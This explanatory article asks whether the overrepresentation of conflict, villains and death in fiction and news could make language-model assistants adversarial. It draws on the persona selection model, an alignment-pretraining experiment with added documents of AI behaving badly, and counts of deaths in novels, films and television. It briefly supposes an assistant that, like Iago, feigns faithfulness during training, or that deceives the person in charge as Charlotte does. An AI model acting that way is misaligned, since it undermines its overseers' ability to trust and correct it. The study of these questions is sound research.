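# Conflict, villains and bad news in the text that language models learn from

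## What could stories and news reports do to a language model's character?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text, called its corpus. The corpus includes web pages, computer code, encyclopaedia entries, forum threads, novels, film subtitles and journalism. Novelists and reporters often write about trouble, such as a murder, a fraud or a war. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these models, and people take advice from these assistants and increasingly let them act on their behalf. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the thrillers and crime reports in the corpus affect how an assistant behaves.

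### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers train a model in stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next, across billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers that govern the model's output. Those numbers gradually come to reflect patterns in the text, so the model learns grammar and history without anyone programming them in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls the resulting model a "base model."

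A base model only continues the text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which the researchers wrote the opening of a short story and the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rest. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been seeking the same job for months. David writes her a lukewarm reference, which reduces her chances.

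To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to represent what Linda believes, what David wants, and how the two differ. Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean a character that a model can represent and act out. A persona can be a character from a novel, a real person such as Barack Obama, or an anonymous member of a web forum. It is distinct from the program, and Anthropic's short summary of the idea compares it to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can discuss even though he isn't real.

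A crude way to get an assistant out of a base model is to give it a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", with a few sample conversations at the top, and let it write the Assistant's next line. Developers go further in post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a finished assistant. They train the model on chosen examples of good answers, and they reward some of its responses and penalise others. The finished model still produces text piece by piece, but usually in the voice of one character.

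### The argument

The case for worrying about stories and news has three premises:

1. Fiction and news overrepresent conflict, which is to say that it takes up a larger share of them than it does of life.
2. A model learns the patterns of its corpus, this one included.
3. Some of what a model learns from its corpus carries over into how the assistant built from it acts.

These are supposed to show that fiction and news make assistants more adversarial, meaning more prone to deceive, threaten or harm people.

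The argument is not valid as it stands, because "some of what a model learns" might be only spelling and the plots of Dickens. To reach the conclusion, the third premise has to be that the expectation of conflict carries over as a disposition, and not merely as knowledge. A detective, for example, can know a lot about burglary without being disposed to commit it. The second premise also has a gap. Novels and newspapers could be full of killing but make up so little of a corpus, compared with manuals and computer code, that the corpus as a whole is fairly peaceful.

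### Depicting harm and doing it

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from the phrase "harmful text", which can refer to four things. A text may depict harm, meaning that someone in it gets hurt. It may use negative words, such as "vile" or "hopeless". It may endorse harm by presenting it as justified or worth imitating. The phrase can also refer to harmful conduct, such as when a person or an AI assistant lies to someone or sabotages their work.

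A murder mystery can be written in a manner very different from the events it depicts. *Murder at the Vicarage* (Christie, 1930) begins with a vicar carving boiled beef at lunch and remarking that anyone who murdered Colonel Protheroe would be doing the world a service. Somebody does murder the colonel, and the rest of the novel is about finding out who. But the book is written as a comedy about parish life, and some of its harsher language has nothing to do with crime. For example, the vicar describes his wife, whom he is very fond of, as "incompetent in every way and extremely trying to live with".

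A novel can depict a character's approval of a crime without endorsing the crime, and this one doesn't endorse murder. Its narrator, the vicar, has just recommended a murder, but he admits in the same sentence that the remark was unsuitable for a clergyman. When the colonel's daughter says that she would be all right if only her father "would be decent and die", the vicar tells her not to say such things.

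Crime reports achieve the same separation in a different way. An invented report might read: "A 43-year-old man died on Tuesday night after an altercation outside the station. Officers have charged a second man, who will appear in court on Friday." This describes a killing with hardly an unpleasant word and no hint that the reporter approves.

People who clean up training data run into this problem. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". Topical pages discuss something harmful, as a news report on a riot does, while toxic pages promote it or give instructions for it. A keyword filter cannot tell these two apart, and will throw out an article on suicide prevention because it contains the term "self-harm". A large language model does better but still makes mistakes. When Mendu and colleagues checked the sorting by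 OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni against that of human experts, about a quarter of the pages it had marked as toxic for hate or violence did not belong there. They attribute its weak results in this category to pages that report an incident without justifying it.

The division into topical and toxic text separates depicting harm from endorsing it, but it doesn't cover conduct, which is what ultimately matters for an assistant. When the base model wrote about David's lukewarm reference, it depicted a betrayal without betraying anyone. If a user asked an assistant to polish a reference for a friend and the assistant quietly weakened it, that would be a harmful act, even if the text was polite throughout.

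### Evidence that conflict takes up too large a share

The overrepresentation ratio measures how much a kind of text overrepresents something. It is the thing's share of the text divided by its share in the world. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) applies this to causes of death in American news, comparing each cause's share of articles with its share of deaths. If a disease accounted for 2 in every 100 deaths and 10 in every 100 articles, its ratio would be 5. A ratio of 1 means that coverage is proportional, and a ratio below 1 means that the text underrepresents the thing.

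The hard part of calculating the ratio is deciding what to count. A methodology note by Acisu (2025) explains how the Our World in Data team did this. The team compared 15 causes, which together cover 76% of American deaths in 2023, so every share is a share of that set and not of all deaths. To exclude obituaries and passing mentions, the team counted an article only if words for the cause appeared in it more than once. It did count articles on prevention or on background matters such as the price of insulin. The search terms for homicide include "assault" and "shooting", though many assaults and shootings kill nobody. The top of the fraction can therefore include events that the bottom, which counts only deaths, leaves out. These choices don't make the method a bad one, but the resulting ratio measures attention to a subject more than it measures the number of deaths described.

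A rare cause of death can have a high ratio of news coverage to deaths even when few articles mention it. If it causes one death in 100,000 and appears in one article in 100, the ratio is 1,000. For a model learning from those articles, the share of articles may matter more than the ratio. Fiction adds another difficulty, because someone has to decide which real population a novel's characters represent.

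A high ratio does not explain itself. One candidate explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more attention or weight than equally large good things. The psychologists Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, distinguish four forms of it:

- Negative potency: a bad event has a stronger effect than a good event of the same objective size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases.
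- Steeper negative gradients: as an event comes closer in space or time, a bad one grows worse faster than a good one grows better.
- Negativity dominance: people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts, so that a cockroach spoils a fine meal while no delicacy redeems a plate of cockroaches.
- Negative differentiation: people have a richer and more varied vocabulary for bad things than for good ones, and more complex ideas about them.

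Rozin and Royzman acknowledge a large body of evidence for positive biases, including the higher frequency of positive words. They also point out that it is hard to establish that a good event and a bad one are equally large without a common scale such as money. Negativity bias is a trait of people, which experimenters can test for in readers, whereas the overrepresentation ratio describes a body of text. Either could exist without the other. An editor with no negativity bias might still print a great many murders, because each murder is a new event and the day's deaths from heart disease are much like yesterday's.

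### Evidence that a model picks the pattern up

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, so a model should learn that thrillers have murders in them. It is less obvious how far that lesson extends. A model bases its predictions on the preceding text, and a page that reads like a crime novel calls for a different continuation from one that reads like a gardening column. A model that keeps the two apart has learned a genre convention, something readers expect from a certain kind of text, and need not predict murders in gardening columns.

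The useful evidence would therefore come from base models, before post-training, continuing passages whose openings give no hint of genre. For example, a passage might open with two neighbours meeting at a gate. If the model's continuations turn violent or treacherous more often than such meetings do in life, some of the convention has spread beyond the genre it came from. If trouble appears only when the opening suggests a thriller, the model has learned a pattern of fiction without applying it to ordinary life. Researchers would also need to measure how often trouble follows in comparable passages of the corpus, since a model may soften or exaggerate what it learned from.

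### Evidence that it reaches the assistant

In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues describe how novels in the training data could affect an assistant even when it is helping with a spreadsheet, an idea they credit to many earlier writers. On this account, a model learns a repertoire of personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them. More formally, pretraining on the corpus gives the model a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like and determines how probable each one is at the start of post-training. Each post-training example is then evidence that strengthens the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer and weakens the rest.

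How much the starting odds from pretraining matter depends on how differently the characters would behave in post-training. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an honest helper would give a certain courteous answer nine times in ten, and a rude character three times in ten. Each such answer in post-training triples the odds of the honest helper against the rude character. After ten answers the odds have grown almost 60,000-fold, and the starting odds hardly matter. But a schemer who pretends to be a faithful servant, like Iago in *Othello*, would also give the courteous answer nine times in ten, so the ten examples leave the odds between him and the honest helper where pretraining put them. If fiction does influence an assistant's character, it seems most likely to do so by changing the odds between characters who would behave equally well in training.

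That is an idealisation, and the theory behind it may be incomplete. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona accounts for. The theory also does not imply that a model that can write a convincing Iago is at all inclined to behave like him. Researchers can look for signs of such an inclination inside a model, for instance with persona vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity that raise or lower the expression of a trait. But an assistant's bad behaviour does not by itself show which part of its training caused it. To find that out, researchers have to change the corpus and keep everything else the same.

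Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four versions of a medium-sized model, each on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced most text about AI with other documents from the same collection, which kept the amount of training the same. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for the third version and well for the fourth. All four then went through identical post-training. Before and after post-training, the researchers tested the models with questions that each offered an AI assistant one acceptable and one unacceptable course of action. They wrote no matching documents for one set of questions, so that they could see whether any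 effect spread beyond the situations in the added text.

The design is weak as a test of conduct, because picking an option from a pair shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which is not quite the same as doing it. It also requires a lot of computing, roughly 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each base model. Tice and colleagues varied what the corpus contained about AI systems, whereas the argument about fiction and news concerns people like David and Colonel Protheroe's killer.

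An equivalent experiment for novels and newspapers would have to vary the amount of conflict in them. It could replace violent stories with peaceful ones of similar length and quality, and crime reports with equally competent reports on other subjects. This would be fairer than removing novels altogether, which would also remove dialogue and most of the careful description of other people's motives, and an assistant might change because it lacked those.

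## Why do stories need conflict and antagonists?

Many writing teachers would doubt that there are enough good peaceful stories to replace the violent ones in an experiment. The Rumpus' *Can You Tell A Story Without Conflict?* (2013) describes "a story needs conflict" as advice that students hear in every creative-writing class. If the advice is right, any corpus with fiction in it will contain a lot of conflict, however carefully developers choose the books. But "conflict" covers everything from a murder to a woman trying to give up smoking. An antagonist is the character or force that opposes a story's main character, and it need not be a villain or even a person.

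### Villainy in the folk tale

In *Morphology of the Folktale*, a Russian study from the 1920s, Propp compared 100 fairy tales and found that the characters varied enormously but their actions hardly varied. Propp called these recurring actions functions and defined each by what it contributes to the plot. If a father gives the hero 100 rubles and the hero buys a wise cat with them, that is a different function from a reward of 100 rubles for bravery at the end of the tale. There are 31 functions. A tale can omit many of them, but those it has nearly always come in the same order.

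Propp worked through the shortest of the tales, "The Swan-Geese", almost word by word:

| Function | What happens in the tale |
|---|---|
| Interdiction | A mother and father tell their daughter to mind her little brother and stay in the yard. |
| Absentation | The parents go out to work. |
| Violation | The girl leaves her brother on the grass and runs into the street to play. |
| Villainy | Swan-geese carry the boy away. |
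| Departure | The girl sets out after them. |
| Test by a donor | A stove will tell her where the geese went if she eats its rye cake. She refuses rudely, and is as rude to an apple tree and a river. |
| Hero's reaction | She meets a hedgehog and leaves it alone, for fear of its spines. Propp counts this as mercy. |
| Guidance | The hedgehog points the way to the hut of the witch Baba Yaga. |
| End of the misfortune | The girl finds her brother playing with golden apples and carries him off. |
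| Pursuit | The geese fly after them. |
| Rescue | She answers the river, the tree and the stove politely this time, and they hide her. |

Longer tales add more events. Before the villainy, the villain may spy on the family and trick the victim. Later the hero may receive a magic horse or sword, fight the villain and win, or perform a difficult task. The list ends with the villain's punishment and the hero's wedding.

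Propp thought a tale must have either villainy or a lack. He considered villainy exceptionally important because it sets the plot going, and he listed 19 forms of it, from stealing crops to threatening to eat someone. Some tales have no villain and begin with a lack instead. Ivan has to leave home in a tale where a dragon abducts his bride, and also in one where he has no bride and goes looking for one.

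Fights are even less common. Propp counted 41 fights with a villain in the 100 tales, and he included card games with the devil. The girl in "The Swan-Geese" never fights anyone. She gets her brother back by stealth, with help from a hedgehog and an oven.

Propp's finding is also limited as evidence about stories in general. He studied only tales about magic and acknowledged that thousands of other tales do not resemble them. He also had ways of accommodating exceptions, which makes his rule hard to refute. For example, the tale of Emelya the Fool begins with Emelya catching a pike, which is neither villainy nor a lack, and Propp treated this as an episode from the middle of a tale that had moved to the front.

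### Rising action

In *Technique of the Drama* (1863), the German novelist and playwright Gustav Freytag made a stronger claim about the stage: "What the drama presents is always a struggle". He held that the force opposing the hero has to appear in human form. He divided a play into five parts: introduction, rise, climax, fall and catastrophe. The "exciting force", the event or decision that starts the action, comes between the introduction and the rise.

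*Romeo and Juliet* opens with a street brawl between two families. The exciting force is Romeo's decision to go to a masked ball at the enemy's house, together with a conversation in which Juliet's father discusses her marriage to another man. The action then rises through four stages: the ball, the garden scene, the secret wedding and the fight in which Romeo kills Juliet's cousin Tybalt. The first three stages are a courtship made dangerous by the feud, so most of the rising action shows two people falling in love.

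Freytag's opponent is not necessarily a villain. He thought it made no difference to the structure which side had the better cause, and he mixed good and evil on both. He remarked that playwrights could more easily do without deaths in an age that was debating the abolition of capital punishment, and that a serious play could end with the opponents reconciled. But he insisted on conflict and suspense, which he called the essence of drama.

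Writing manuals apply a similar rule to single scenes, where somebody should want something and somebody or something should be in the way. Lajos Egri, a manual-writer quoted in *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing* (Oh, 2025), blamed the author when a character did not resist. He thought the author had failed to find the moment when the character was "not only ready, but eager to fight".

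### Enemies, storms and bad habits

Teachers commonly sort conflicts by what the main character struggles against: another character, an institution or society, nature, or themselves. A reader or a model could learn quite different things from each kind about how people treat each other.

*Othello* is a clear case of one character working against another. Iago wants to ruin Othello, and does it by gaining his trust and lying to him. A model that learns to continue this play has to learn how a person plans a betrayal. But opposed aims don't always produce hostility. Two sisters who both want their mother's house are in conflict, and they might settle it by drawing lots.

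In Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, the fisherman Santiago struggles for days to land a marlin, and then sharks eat it. The book is violent, but Santiago has no human enemy, and the boy who looks after him on shore brings him coffee. A conflict with oneself involves even less hostility. The heroine of *Bridget Jones's Diary* resolves to smoke less, drink less and avoid unsuitable men, and much of the comedy comes from her failure to keep these resolutions.

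Conflict with an institution is harder to classify. In the children's novel *Charlotte's Web*, the pig Wilbur is due for slaughter, as is normal on a farm, though the farmer, Mr Zuckerman, bears him no ill will. Wilbur's friend Charlotte, a spider, saves him by writing words of praise in her web, so that people take him for a miraculous pig. She is deceiving Zuckerman, and readers side with her throughout. If an AI assistant can learn anything about conduct from stories, this may be a more awkward lesson than Iago's, because the deceiver is kind and she deceives the person in charge.

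A researcher who counted every conflict in a corpus as hostile would therefore include many conflicts with bad weather or cigarettes. Counting only villains would leave out Charlotte.

### Plots without an opponent

The usual counterexample to the rule that stories need conflict is kishōtenketsu, a four-part form that began in Chinese poetry and has counterparts in Korea and Japan. Its Japanese name lists the parts. *Ki* introduces the situation, *shō* develops it, *ten* brings in something unexpected that changes how the reader sees it, and *ketsu* ties them together. Oh explains that such a story can contain conflict, but conflict does not have to drive it. The main character may be passive, and the high point is a change of perspective rather than the decisive turn in a struggle that Freytag would expect.

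One of Oh's examples is Emi Yagi's novel *Diary of a Void*. Ms Shibata is tired of clearing up after her male colleagues' meetings, so she falsely tells them that she is pregnant. The chapters follow the forty weeks of a pregnancy, during which she pads her belly, leaves work early and enjoys the free time. The story turns when an acquaintance from her maternity aerobics class complains one night about how hard pregnancy is, and Ms Shibata realises how alone everyone is. No antagonist opposes her and nobody defeats her, but she deceives everyone she works with for the length of the book. A plot with no antagonist can therefore still contain the sort of conduct that people worry about in an AI assistant.

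In Oh's other main example, Eto Mori's *Colorful*, a dead soul has to live in the body of Makoto, a boy who has killed himself, and find out what the soul did wrong in its own past life. The turn comes when the soul discovers that it is Makoto. This kind of turn is closer to Western drama than the usual contrast suggests. Freytag discusses the Greek fondness for recognition scenes, and in *King Oedipus* the man hunting for a killer learns that he is the killer.

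Several writers have used the form to attack the rule that stories need conflict. In *The Significance of Plot Without Conflict*, the art collective Still Eating Oranges (2012) complained that workshops and online guides treat this rule as dogma. It called the Western belief that plot and conflict are inseparable "insular nonsense", but wanted to keep three- and five-act plots as tools for certain stories. In *The Moon Is Beautiful Tonight* (The Millions, 2018), a writer who draws on East Asian conventions recalls workshop friends saying that the writer's stories have no conflict.

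In *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction*, the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin also complained about what stories leave out. By her figures, people in the warmer regions where humans evolved gathered 65 to 80 percent of their food, but the mammoth hunters "spectacularly occupy the cave wall and the mind". She wanted fewer stories built like a spear and more built like a bag, which holds things together.

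Defenders of the rule reply that kishōtenketsu does have conflict, since the third part clashes with the first two and the fourth resolves the clash. *Diary of a Void* certainly has tension, because the reader waits for somebody to notice the padding. But the reply depends on stretching the meaning of "conflict". Some good stories have very little conflict in the narrow sense of characters with opposed aims acting against each other. Almost every story has it in the wide sense of anything unsettled that a reader wants settled, but that sense also covers things that aren't stories, such as crosswords. The rule is probably true in the wide sense, but then it gives no reason to expect villains.

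The critics have a weaker case when they treat conflict as a modern Western invention. The rule as workshops teach it may be one, but villains were plentiful in the tales that Propp studied. He thought the form was purest among peasants with little exposure to outside influence, so the villains presumably did not come from writing manuals. The contrast between East and West is also too simple. Oh reports that the linguist Ryuko Kubota warns against describing a whole culture's writing from a handful of works and points out that some native English speakers use the four-part pattern in their essays.

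Romance and domestic fiction also test the rule. A love story usually needs something to keep the couple apart, but in *Pride and Prejudice* the lovers' misjudgements of each other do much to separate them. Elizabeth Gaskell's *Cranford*, which Le Guin counts among the books important to her in Library of America's *From Ursula K. Le Guin* (2024), follows the small affairs of a country town. Its biggest crisis comes when a bank fails and Miss Matty loses her savings. Her loss is what Propp calls a lack, and her friends respond with kindness, secretly pooling money to support her.

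Fan fiction goes further with "fluff", stories in which, according to the advice site Writers Helping Writers, readers simply imagine what characters they love might say or do. Fluff probably works with so little plot because its readers are already fond of the characters. A novelist has to interest readers in characters they don't know, and trouble is a quick way to do it.

### Why audiences want threat

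None of this explains why so much of the trouble in fiction is dangerous. More novels are about murder than about lost umbrellas, even though either would give a character something to pursue.

One explanation is that stories are practice for real events. Acerbi, in *The ordeal simulation hypothesis*, compares them to a flight simulator, in which pilots can rehearse an emergency without dying. Being unprepared for a bad event is worse than being unprepared for a good one, so on this view stories should mostly be about bad events. Acerbi, Olivier Morin and Oleg Sobchuk tested a stricter version, which predicts that fiction will favour "ordeals", threats that are severe, rare and possible to respond to when they happen. An attack by a murderer qualifies, but heart disease doesn't, because the useful response is to prevent it, and neither does lightning, because the victim can't respond.

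The prediction did well on novels, which overrepresent killings and accidents more than natural deaths. It did poorly when the three researchers compared novels with private letters and diaries. If fiction in particular served as rehearsal for danger, words such as "kill" and "murder" should have been more common in the novels, while words for death in general should not. Both kinds of word were about equally common in the two collections. This is a fairly rough test, since "kill" can be figurative, as in "my shoes are killing me", but it counts against a theory that applies only to fiction. Acerbi suspects that it was a mistake to look for such a theory. A more direct test of whether reading works as practice would be to check whether people who read about attacks cope with danger better than people who don't.

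Morbid curiosity, the wish to find out about dangerous or gruesome things, fits the letters and diaries better, because it should apply to true stories as much as invented ones. But it explains nothing if it only means that people read about murder because they are curious about murder. To avoid this circularity, psychologists have to measure the trait separately, for instance with a questionnaire about other subjects, and see whether it predicts what people choose to read. The theory would be weakened if the most curious people read no more thrillers than anyone else.

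Freytag's "suspense" suggests a third possibility, that readers mainly want to know how things will turn out and danger makes them care more. If this were the whole explanation, a courtship or a cup final should interest them as much as a murder when the outcome is as uncertain and the stakes are as high. A consistent preference for murder stories would count against this explanation, and so would readers' habit of rereading thrillers whose endings they already know.

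False news is a useful comparison because its writers can make up whatever they think will attract people. In a small sample of online misinformation, Acerbi found about five times as many negative articles as positive ones. This suggests that people are generally drawn to bad things, which may be the negativity bias that Rozin and Royzman describe. Acerbi also reports that English-language fiction has grown steadily more negative over the past two centuries, and a lasting human taste cannot explain that change by itself. Something that changed in that time, such as who bought novels or what publishers wanted, must have played a part.

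## How far does fiction overstate killing and death?

Film characters also talk about killing more than they used to. In a December 2024 paper in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Babak Fotouhi of the University of Maryland and his colleagues analysed the subtitles of 166,534 English-language films from 1970 to 2020. According to Maryland Today's *‘Murderous Verbs’ and a Movie Mayhem Surge*, they counted the verbs formed from "kill" and "murder" and divided by the number of all verbs in the dialogue. The share varied widely from year to year but rose over the five decades. It rose in both crime films and other films, but faster in crime films. Meanwhile, the American homicide rate fell far below its level of half a century ago.

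The researchers counted only active statements such as "She killed him". They excluded passives, denials, questions and other violence such as stabbing. Amir Tohidi, one of the researchers, told his lab, the University of Pennsylvania's computational social science lab (CSSLab), that they wanted a lower bound and wanted to avoid arguments about what counts as violence. The bound is very low for a murder mystery, because the suspects spend much of their time asking who killed the victim and denying that they did. The count also leaves out gunfights without dialogue.

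CSSLab puts the share of films with violent language, in this narrow sense, at 6.97%. The National's *Murders and killings have surged in movies over the past 50 years* (2024) reports a rise from 0.21% of films in the early 1970s to 0.37% in 2020, which doesn't fit with 7% of films overall. These figures are presumably shares of verbs, which would mean a rise from about one verb in 480 to one in 270. Even then, they can hardly be averages over all the films. If only 7% of films had any such verbs, the verbs would have to make up about 4% of all the verbs in those films, which is implausibly high for dialogue. The figures make more sense as averages over the films that had at least one such verb.

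Fotouhi says that film characters refer to killing far more often than people do in real life. To measure the difference, researchers would need to know what share of the verbs in everyday conversation refer to killing, because dividing a share of verbs by a homicide rate wouldn't give a meaningful figure.

Researchers who watch films get much higher figures. CNN's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies has tripled* describes a study of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012. Of the films since 1985, 94% had at least one violent scene. Some of the gap between 7% and 94% arises because the study covered hits instead of all films, and some because it counted violent scenes instead of two verbs. A model trained on subtitles learns only from a film's dialogue.

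### Deaths in novels

Deaths are easier to compare with real life than verbs are, because real populations have death rates. In *Why people die in novels*, Morin, Acerbi and Sobchuk used Wikipedia's plot summaries of 744 twentieth-century American novels. They took one novel per author and left out books for children and teenagers. Nearly half the novels were general fiction, and the rest were science fiction, fantasy or "violent fiction", which covered thrillers and crime, spy and war novels. They counted the characters each summary identified individually and noted which ones died and how. About a third of the summaries mentioned no deaths.

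To calculate a yearly death rate, they also had to know how much time each plot covered, which was hard to tell from a summary. Two of them separately picked the plots that seemed to last a year or less. They kept the 180 novels they agreed on and treated each as lasting exactly a year. For comparison, they used the death rates of Americans aged 15 to 49 in 1990, since main characters in novels tend to be fairly young.

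| Cause of death | Real deaths per 100,000 people a year | Deaths per 100,000 characters a year | How many times higher in novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 173 | 19,000 | 110 |
| Natural causes | 107 | 3,131 | 29 |
| Accidents | 34 | 2,052 | 60 |
| Suicide | 16 | 2,068 | 129 |
| Homicide | 15 | 10,909 | 727 |

Nearly one character in five dies in these novels, and about one in nine is a homicide victim. Acerbi's own summary of the work puts the overall gap at three orders of magnitude, but a 110-fold gap is only about two. Morin and colleagues also looked at places much more dangerous than the United States, including Afghanistan and South Africa. The highest real homicide rate they arrived at was 91 per 100,000, and the rate in the novels is still 120 times that.

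The figure of 727 is probably too high, even for American novels. Violent fiction makes up 43% of the 180 novels but only 21% of the full sample. In the general fiction among the 180, the homicide rate is 6,233 per 100,000, or about 416 times the real one. Wikipedia's summaries also leave out many minor characters, and are more likely to mention those who are murdered. Errors about how long the plots last could make the rates too high or too low. If the plots lasted three years on average, the true rates would be a third of those in the table, whereas a plot that takes a week would have a much higher yearly rate than the researchers gave it.

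A novelist also chooses which year of a character's life to write about. Colonel Protheroe presumably lived for decades before he was murdered, and Christie left those years out. The death rate in a novel reflects this choice as well as how dangerous its world is.

### One ratio from start to finish

The overrepresentation ratio gets round the problem of time, because it compares shares of deaths and doesn't need a yearly rate. For homicide in novels, the calculation goes like this:

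1. Take the 489 novels whose summaries mention at least one death. For each one, find the share of its deaths that are homicides, and average these shares. The result is 0.44.
2. Find the same share for Americans aged 15 to 49 in 1990. It is 0.08.
3. Divide 0.44 by 0.08. The ratio is 5.5.

This is much less than 727, though both figures are about homicide in the same collection of novels. They differ because characters die more often from all causes. In the 180 novels with short plots, characters die 110 times as often as real adults do. Homicides account for 57% of those deaths, compared with 8.7% in reality, a share 6.6 times as high. Multiplying 110 by 6.6 gives roughly 727. The exaggeration therefore comes more from how often characters die than from how they die.

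The ratio of 5.5 also depends on some choices. For general fiction alone, the homicide share is 0.27 and the ratio falls to 3.4. The original ratio falls to about 3 with the highest real share that Morin and colleagues found, 0.14. Including old people in the real population would raise the ratio a great deal, because they die mostly of disease.

Novels overrepresent accidents per character but underrepresent them as a share of deaths. Accidents kill characters at 60 times the rate they kill real people, yet they account for only 8% of deaths in novels, compared with 19% in reality, a ratio of 0.4. The shares of all causes must add up to 100%, so homicide's larger share in novels leaves less for other causes.

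### Letters and diaries

The ordeal hypothesis did not predict that natural deaths would be 29 times too common in novels, but the comparison with private writing is stronger evidence against it. Morin and colleagues compared 811 novels by women with 10,810 letters and diary entries by 156 American women, none of whom had published anything in her lifetime. They built a statistical model to predict how often words for violent death appear in a document. Adding the type of document to the model, either novel or private writing, did not improve its predictions.

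Sobchuk read every passage in the letters and diaries that contained one of these words to check how many were figures of speech. In more than three quarters of them, the word referred to an actual killing, execution or war. But the word list includes "war", and the documents run from 1675 to 1953, so a woman writing home in 1863 could have mentioned violent death because of war rather than murder. The result doesn't show whether private papers describe as many murders as novels do.

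The first premise of the argument about language models compares fiction with life, but a developer who takes novels out of a corpus has to replace them with other writing. People writing about their own lives also leave out the uneventful days, so a corpus with letters in place of novels might contain just as many words about killing.

### Soap operas and cartoons

A soap opera follows the same characters for years, so its writers can't skip the quiet parts of their lives as easily as a novelist can. *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television* (Crayford, Hooper and Evans, 1997) compared the number of deaths in *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* from 1985 to mid-1997 with the number expected among real people of the same ages in the same years. Characters in *Coronation Street* died 3.5 times as often as expected, and those in *EastEnders* 7.7 times. *EastEnders* had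 only 17 deaths, so the margin of error on its figure is wide, from about 4 to 11 times.

The *BMJ* published this study just before Christmas, and the researchers jokingly advise characters to wear protective clothing, but the calculation is serious. An exaggeration of 3.5 or 7.7 times is far smaller than the 110 times in the novels. Some of the difference must come from genre, since American thrillers are not much like *Coronation Street*. The rest may well come from the researchers following characters through their uneventful years.

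Age explains much of the difference between deaths in soap operas and real deaths. Crayford and colleagues found that "external" causes, which include murder, suicide, overdoses, car accidents and one plane crash, accounted for 64% of the deaths in four soap operas and only 3.2% of all deaths in the United Kingdom, a ratio of 20. But most real deaths are of old people, who seldom die of external causes, and the soap characters who died were fairly young. When the researchers adjusted for age, the ratio fell to 2.7.

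*CARTOONS KILL* (Colman, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2014), another Christmas paper in the *BMJ*, timed the first on-screen death of an important character in 45 of the highest-grossing children's animated films and 90 successful dramas for adults. Two thirds of the animated films had such a death, compared with half of the dramas. At any given point in a film, the risk of a first death was about 2.5 times as high in the animated films, and the risk of a first death by murder was 2.8 times as high, though the true figure for murder could be anywhere from barely above 1 to more than 7.

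These comparisons are between films, so they don't give an overrepresentation ratio. They also make adult films look less deadly than they are, because Colman and colleagues left out action and adventure films and counted only the first death in each film. Many of the animated deaths involve no villain. In *Finding Nemo*, for example, a barracuda eats the mother about four minutes into the film. Still, a developer who wanted peaceful stories could not get them just by choosing children's stories.

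### Violence on television

The longest series of counts covers American television. *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) reports on 1,674 programmes from 1967 to 1979. The researchers usually recorded one week of network drama each autumn, in the evenings and on weekend mornings, and trained coders noted every scene in which somebody hurt or killed someone or credibly threatened to. Eighty percent of the programmes contained violence, at an average of 7.5 violent episodes an hour. Children's weekend programmes averaged 17.6 an hour and evening programmes 5.2.

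Gerbner and Signorielli (1990), in *Violence Profile 1967 Through 1988-89*, found much the same in later seasons. More than 70% of evening programmes contained violence, about half of the characters committed some, and 10% committed murder. *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas and homicides attributable to firearms* reports that the share of segments with violence in popular evening dramas stayed below half, rising from 22.4% in 2000 to 41.4% in 2011 and then falling to 27.1% in 2018.

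Gerbner's team calculated a violence index by adding five numbers: the percentage of programmes with violence, twice the number of violent episodes per programme, twice the number per hour, the percentage of characters involved in violence and the percentage involved in killing. In 1979, children's weekend programmes scored about 210 (91.9 + 9.2 + 34.4 + 74.8 + 0) and evening programmes scored 153. The index therefore rated the children's programmes as much more violent, even though none of their major characters killed anyone or died by violence that year.

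Critics complained that the index combined unlike measures and that the doubling was arbitrary. Gerbner and colleagues replied that the five numbers mostly rise and fall together, and do so slightly more closely with the doubling. This is a fair defence of using the index to follow a trend, but a weaker one of using it to measure how violent a programme is, particularly for children's television, where they found that killing became rarer as other violence became more frequent.

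There is also a dispute about what to count. The coders included slapstick, accidents and natural disasters if they hurt someone or threatened to. Gerbner and colleagues argued that viewers can learn from comic violence too, and that a scripted accident still shows the audience which sorts of people get hurt. This suits their aim of finding out whether television makes people fearful, but it is a drawback for measuring adversarial behaviour, because a character who drowns in a flood has no enemy. They also did not compare their counts with real life, so although five violent episodes an hour is surely far more than most people see, the counts do not show how many times more.

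### Counting villains

All these researchers counted deaths, violent acts or words. None of them measured what share of the characters in published fiction are villains, which would bear more directly on whether a model learns to expect bad people. The number of deaths is a poor substitute because one poisoner can kill five people, and a country-house mystery may have a single murderer among a dozen guests who have done nothing seriously wrong.

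Among the major television characters of 1969 to 1979, Gerbner and colleagues found nearly two killers for every character killed, which suggests that many of the dead were minor characters. But counting killers is also a poor way to count villains, because it includes a sheriff who shoots an outlaw and leaves out a swindler who ruins a family.

Gerbner's coders sorted characters into good and bad, but had some trouble agreeing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.93 for a character's sex in the samples from 1969 to 1976. For good or bad they scored 0.69 in those years, and only 0.57 in 1979. Anyone who tried this with novels would probably have to ask about particular acts instead, such as whether a character lies to someone for gain or harms someone without provocation.

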